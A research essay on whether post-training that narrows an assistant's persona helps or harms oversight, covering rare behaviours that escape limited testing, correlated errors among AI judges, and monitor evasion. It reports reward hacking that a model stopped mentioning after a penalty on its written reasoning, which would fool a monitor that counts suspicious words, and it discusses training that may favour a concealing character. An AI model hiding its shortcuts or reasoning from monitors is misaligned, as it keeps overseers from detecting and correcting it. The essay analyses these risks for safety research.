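Expected harm is greatest when a behaviour's rate is about one divided by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, training that cuts the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 makes the expected harm hundreds of times greater, because the developers would almost certainly have caught and fixed the more common version. Cutting the rate further, to 1 in 100,000, removes most of that harm. Narrowing is therefore most dangerous when it makes a character rare enough to escape the available tests but not rare enough to be negligible in use.

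The calculation assumes that tests resemble real use. Suppose the behaviour appears in 10% of long emotional conversations, which make up 1% of all use. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but 29 tests using long emotional conversations give a 95% chance of finding it. If the auditors test only coding requests and the behaviour never appears there, they will not find it however many tests they run.

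Targeted testing is the strongest reply from defenders of narrowing, because auditors can use a theory of which characters exist and what brings them out to decide what to test. It doesn't help them find a character nobody has thought of, or one that appears in response to a cue they don't know.

### When agreement stops being informative

When reward training makes a model overconfident, asking it the same question several times is a less useful way to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If a right-or-wrong reward raises an answer's share of samples from 60% to 99%, ten samples will all give that answer about 90% of the time, even though it is no more likely to be right.

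Agreement among samples can be misleading without any such change. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimation, or guessing quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. For a given question, a model's repeated guesses scattered independently around their average, but the average was often wrong. Across questions, the errors of two guesses therefore had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model, compared with 0.59 when they came from different models.

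If the correlation between errors is ρ, then n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent ones. By this formula, ten guesses from one model are worth 1.1 independent guesses, and one guess from each of ten models is worth 1.6. Both correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the questions included a few enormous quantities that every model misjudged.

That study did not vary how narrow the models were, so it can't show that narrowing causes shared error. The Olmo comparison comes closer. It compared two equally accurate models, and the more varied one gained more from majority voting. But the two models were trained differently, and the extra variety was in solutions to algebra problems, which can differ without any difference in persona.

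### Overseers that share the model's errors

Developers increasingly use one model to check another. A judge without an answer key will approve a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice would have given 33%, although that baseline is too low if one wrong option is especially tempting. Judges also overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, as expected if judges approve mistakes they would have made.

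Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of shared mistakes that also uses the probabilities the models assign. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o. Then

observed agreement = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summed over the options

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × w

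CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and w is the average of 1 divided by the number of wrong options. CAPA stands for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. If two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.72 then gives a CAPA of 0.19. Independent models would score 0, and a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

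Nine judge models marked free-text answers by 39 models, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. Some of this was deserved, since models that resemble a capable judge tend to be more accurate. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

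In a separate comparison of 130 models, the models' mistakes became more similar as their accuracy rose, and the trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. This is suggestive evidence against post-training. Goel and colleagues warn that they have not established the causes or effects of this similarity, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

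Later tests confirm that models share errors, but they give less support for reward training as the cause. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a correlation of 0.56. Two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

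The stronger judges still made fewer shared mistakes. They were right about 92% of the time, so with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, two of them would both be wrong on about 5% of questions. Two of the small judges, which had 66% accuracy and a correlation of 0.20 when all of them used the same style of prompt, would both be wrong on about 16%. A developer worried about mistakes that both judges miss would choose the stronger pair, even though its second judge adds less information.

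Errors in the reference labels could also explain part of the high correlation. If 3% of the labels were wrong and three accurate judges all answered those questions correctly, they would all be marked wrong together. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36 among otherwise independent judges with a measured accuracy of 92%.

Hossain and colleagues also came closest to testing reinforcement learning in isolation. They trained three open models as judges with GRPO and compared them with the originals on the same 1,178 questions. The average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so reinforcement learning does not always make judges' errors more alike. But the training was light, raising accuracy only from 61.3% to 62.0%, and the models were already post-trained assistants. A long run on a base model might have a different effect.

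Similarity in what models write does not reliably predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended requests, then checked which pairs made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. After controlling for accuracy, they found almost no relationship between shared mistakes and the difference in meaning between answers, which is the usual measure in studies of convergence between companies' models.

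A measure based on file compression did better. It measures how much space a program saves by compressing two models' answers together, adjusted for which characters the answers contain. Pairs with less structure in common shared fewer errors on all ten tests, though the average rank correlation was a modest −0.22. An auditor who wants a judge with different blind spots should therefore test directly for different mistakes, since different opinions or metaphors are a poor guide.

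Correlated errors are also a problem in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because all forecasters' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have identical errors, even though neither made a mistake.

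Narrowing could weaken oversight more directly by making a model that judges another model's text too lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, including their own. If post-training made the writing model and the judging model express the same character, more of the writer's text would be predictable to the judge, which might then score it too highly. A judge that could read the text as a different persona might avoid this.

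Changing the persona would not help with a distinction that the network cannot make at all. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If a system responds identically to two inputs, its reports about them must also be identical, so it can't discover the difference by examining them one at a time. It can learn of the difference only from another system that does distinguish them. Every persona of a network lacks the information that the network discards, which is a reason to vary the overseers by training them separately as well as by prompting them differently.

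### Removing the sign and keeping the behaviour

Training can also make a behaviour harder to see without making it rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

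In this small training run, which was not part of any released model, open discussion of shortcuts, as measured by associated wording, fell by 61%, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, discussion stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

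These figures measure different things. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall would then have come from the model writing less about each shortcut. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though shortcuts had become more common.

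The experiment concerns written reasoning, not personas, but it is relevant by analogy because developers also train against visible signs of unwanted characters. If raters mark down every resentful remark, the training could make a resentful character less likely or produce one that never mentions its resentment, and default spread would fall in both cases.

The persona selection model gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Marks and colleagues advise against training an assistant to claim that it has no system prompt when it has one, because the character most likely to give that reply is a liar. They recommend training it to say that it can't disclose the prompt. By the same reasoning, training a warm and human-like assistant to deny having emotions may favour a character that conceals them. Marks and colleagues don't report experiments that test these predictions.

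A defender of narrowing can reply that reward training often reduces the behaviour itself. Testing this requires a measure of the behaviour that the reward did not use. In the Gemini run, the solutions provided that measure. For personas, it could be the model's behaviour in situations unlike those in training, or a detector that developers kept out of training.

### The average answer and the worst one

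Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "predictable" in two senses. Suppose one model answers as the usual assistant in 60% of conversations, as a hostile character in 0.01%, and as various harmless characters in the rest. A second model answers as the usual assistant in 99.9% of conversations and as the hostile character in 0.1%, so its effective number of personas is only 1.01. Someone who always predicts the usual assistant will be right far more often with the second model, even though it is ten times as likely to be hostile.

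Narrowing could just as easily remove the hostile character along with the harmless ones. A measure of average variety gives almost no weight to a character with a 0.1% share, so a fall in variety can't show whether the hostile character was removed too. Studies of default spread typically draw between 10 and 50 answers to each request, which is enough to describe the usual answer but far too few to estimate how often a request produces something rare.

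Using one character for everyone also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose 1% of possible characters would give dangerous advice in some unusual emergency. If a model draws a new character for every conversation, about 1% of the people in that emergency will get the bad advice. If it always uses the same character, there is a 1% chance that everyone in that emergency will get the bad advice, and otherwise nobody will. The expected harm is the same, but a single character risks a much larger disaster. It is also much easier to check, because a single test of that emergency would reveal the flaw, so which arrangement is safer depends on whether auditors think to run that test.

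### Which arguments have been tested

None of the studies discussed here compared models that differ only in persona range. The controlled GRPO comparison isolates the effect of a short period of reward training on shared errors, but it did not measure whether the judges' personas changed. Google's comparison comes close to isolating the effect of a penalty on visible reasoning. The Olmo voting comparison uses models with different training but roughly equal first-attempt accuracy. Each result supports part of an argument about oversight, but drawing a conclusion about personas from any of them requires a further assumption.

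The central claims on the other side are also untested in this sense. Evidence supports the persona selection model's claim that training examples shift an assistant's character, but no one has shown that auditors predict a narrow model's behaviour in new situations better than a broad one's, or that they find more of its faults. The calculation about rare behaviour does not depend on an experiment, but its practical importance depends on how much training reduces how often harmful characters appear, which tests of a few dozen answers cannot measure.

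Researchers could start with the ordinary and persona-mixed models that Oh and colleagues trained, because they share a starting model, a set of problems and a reward. They could plant the same rare fault in both, give two groups of auditors the same number of conversations, and count how many in each group find it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Applying it to both models could help show whether training had made a character rarer or had only rewarded the model for hiding it.
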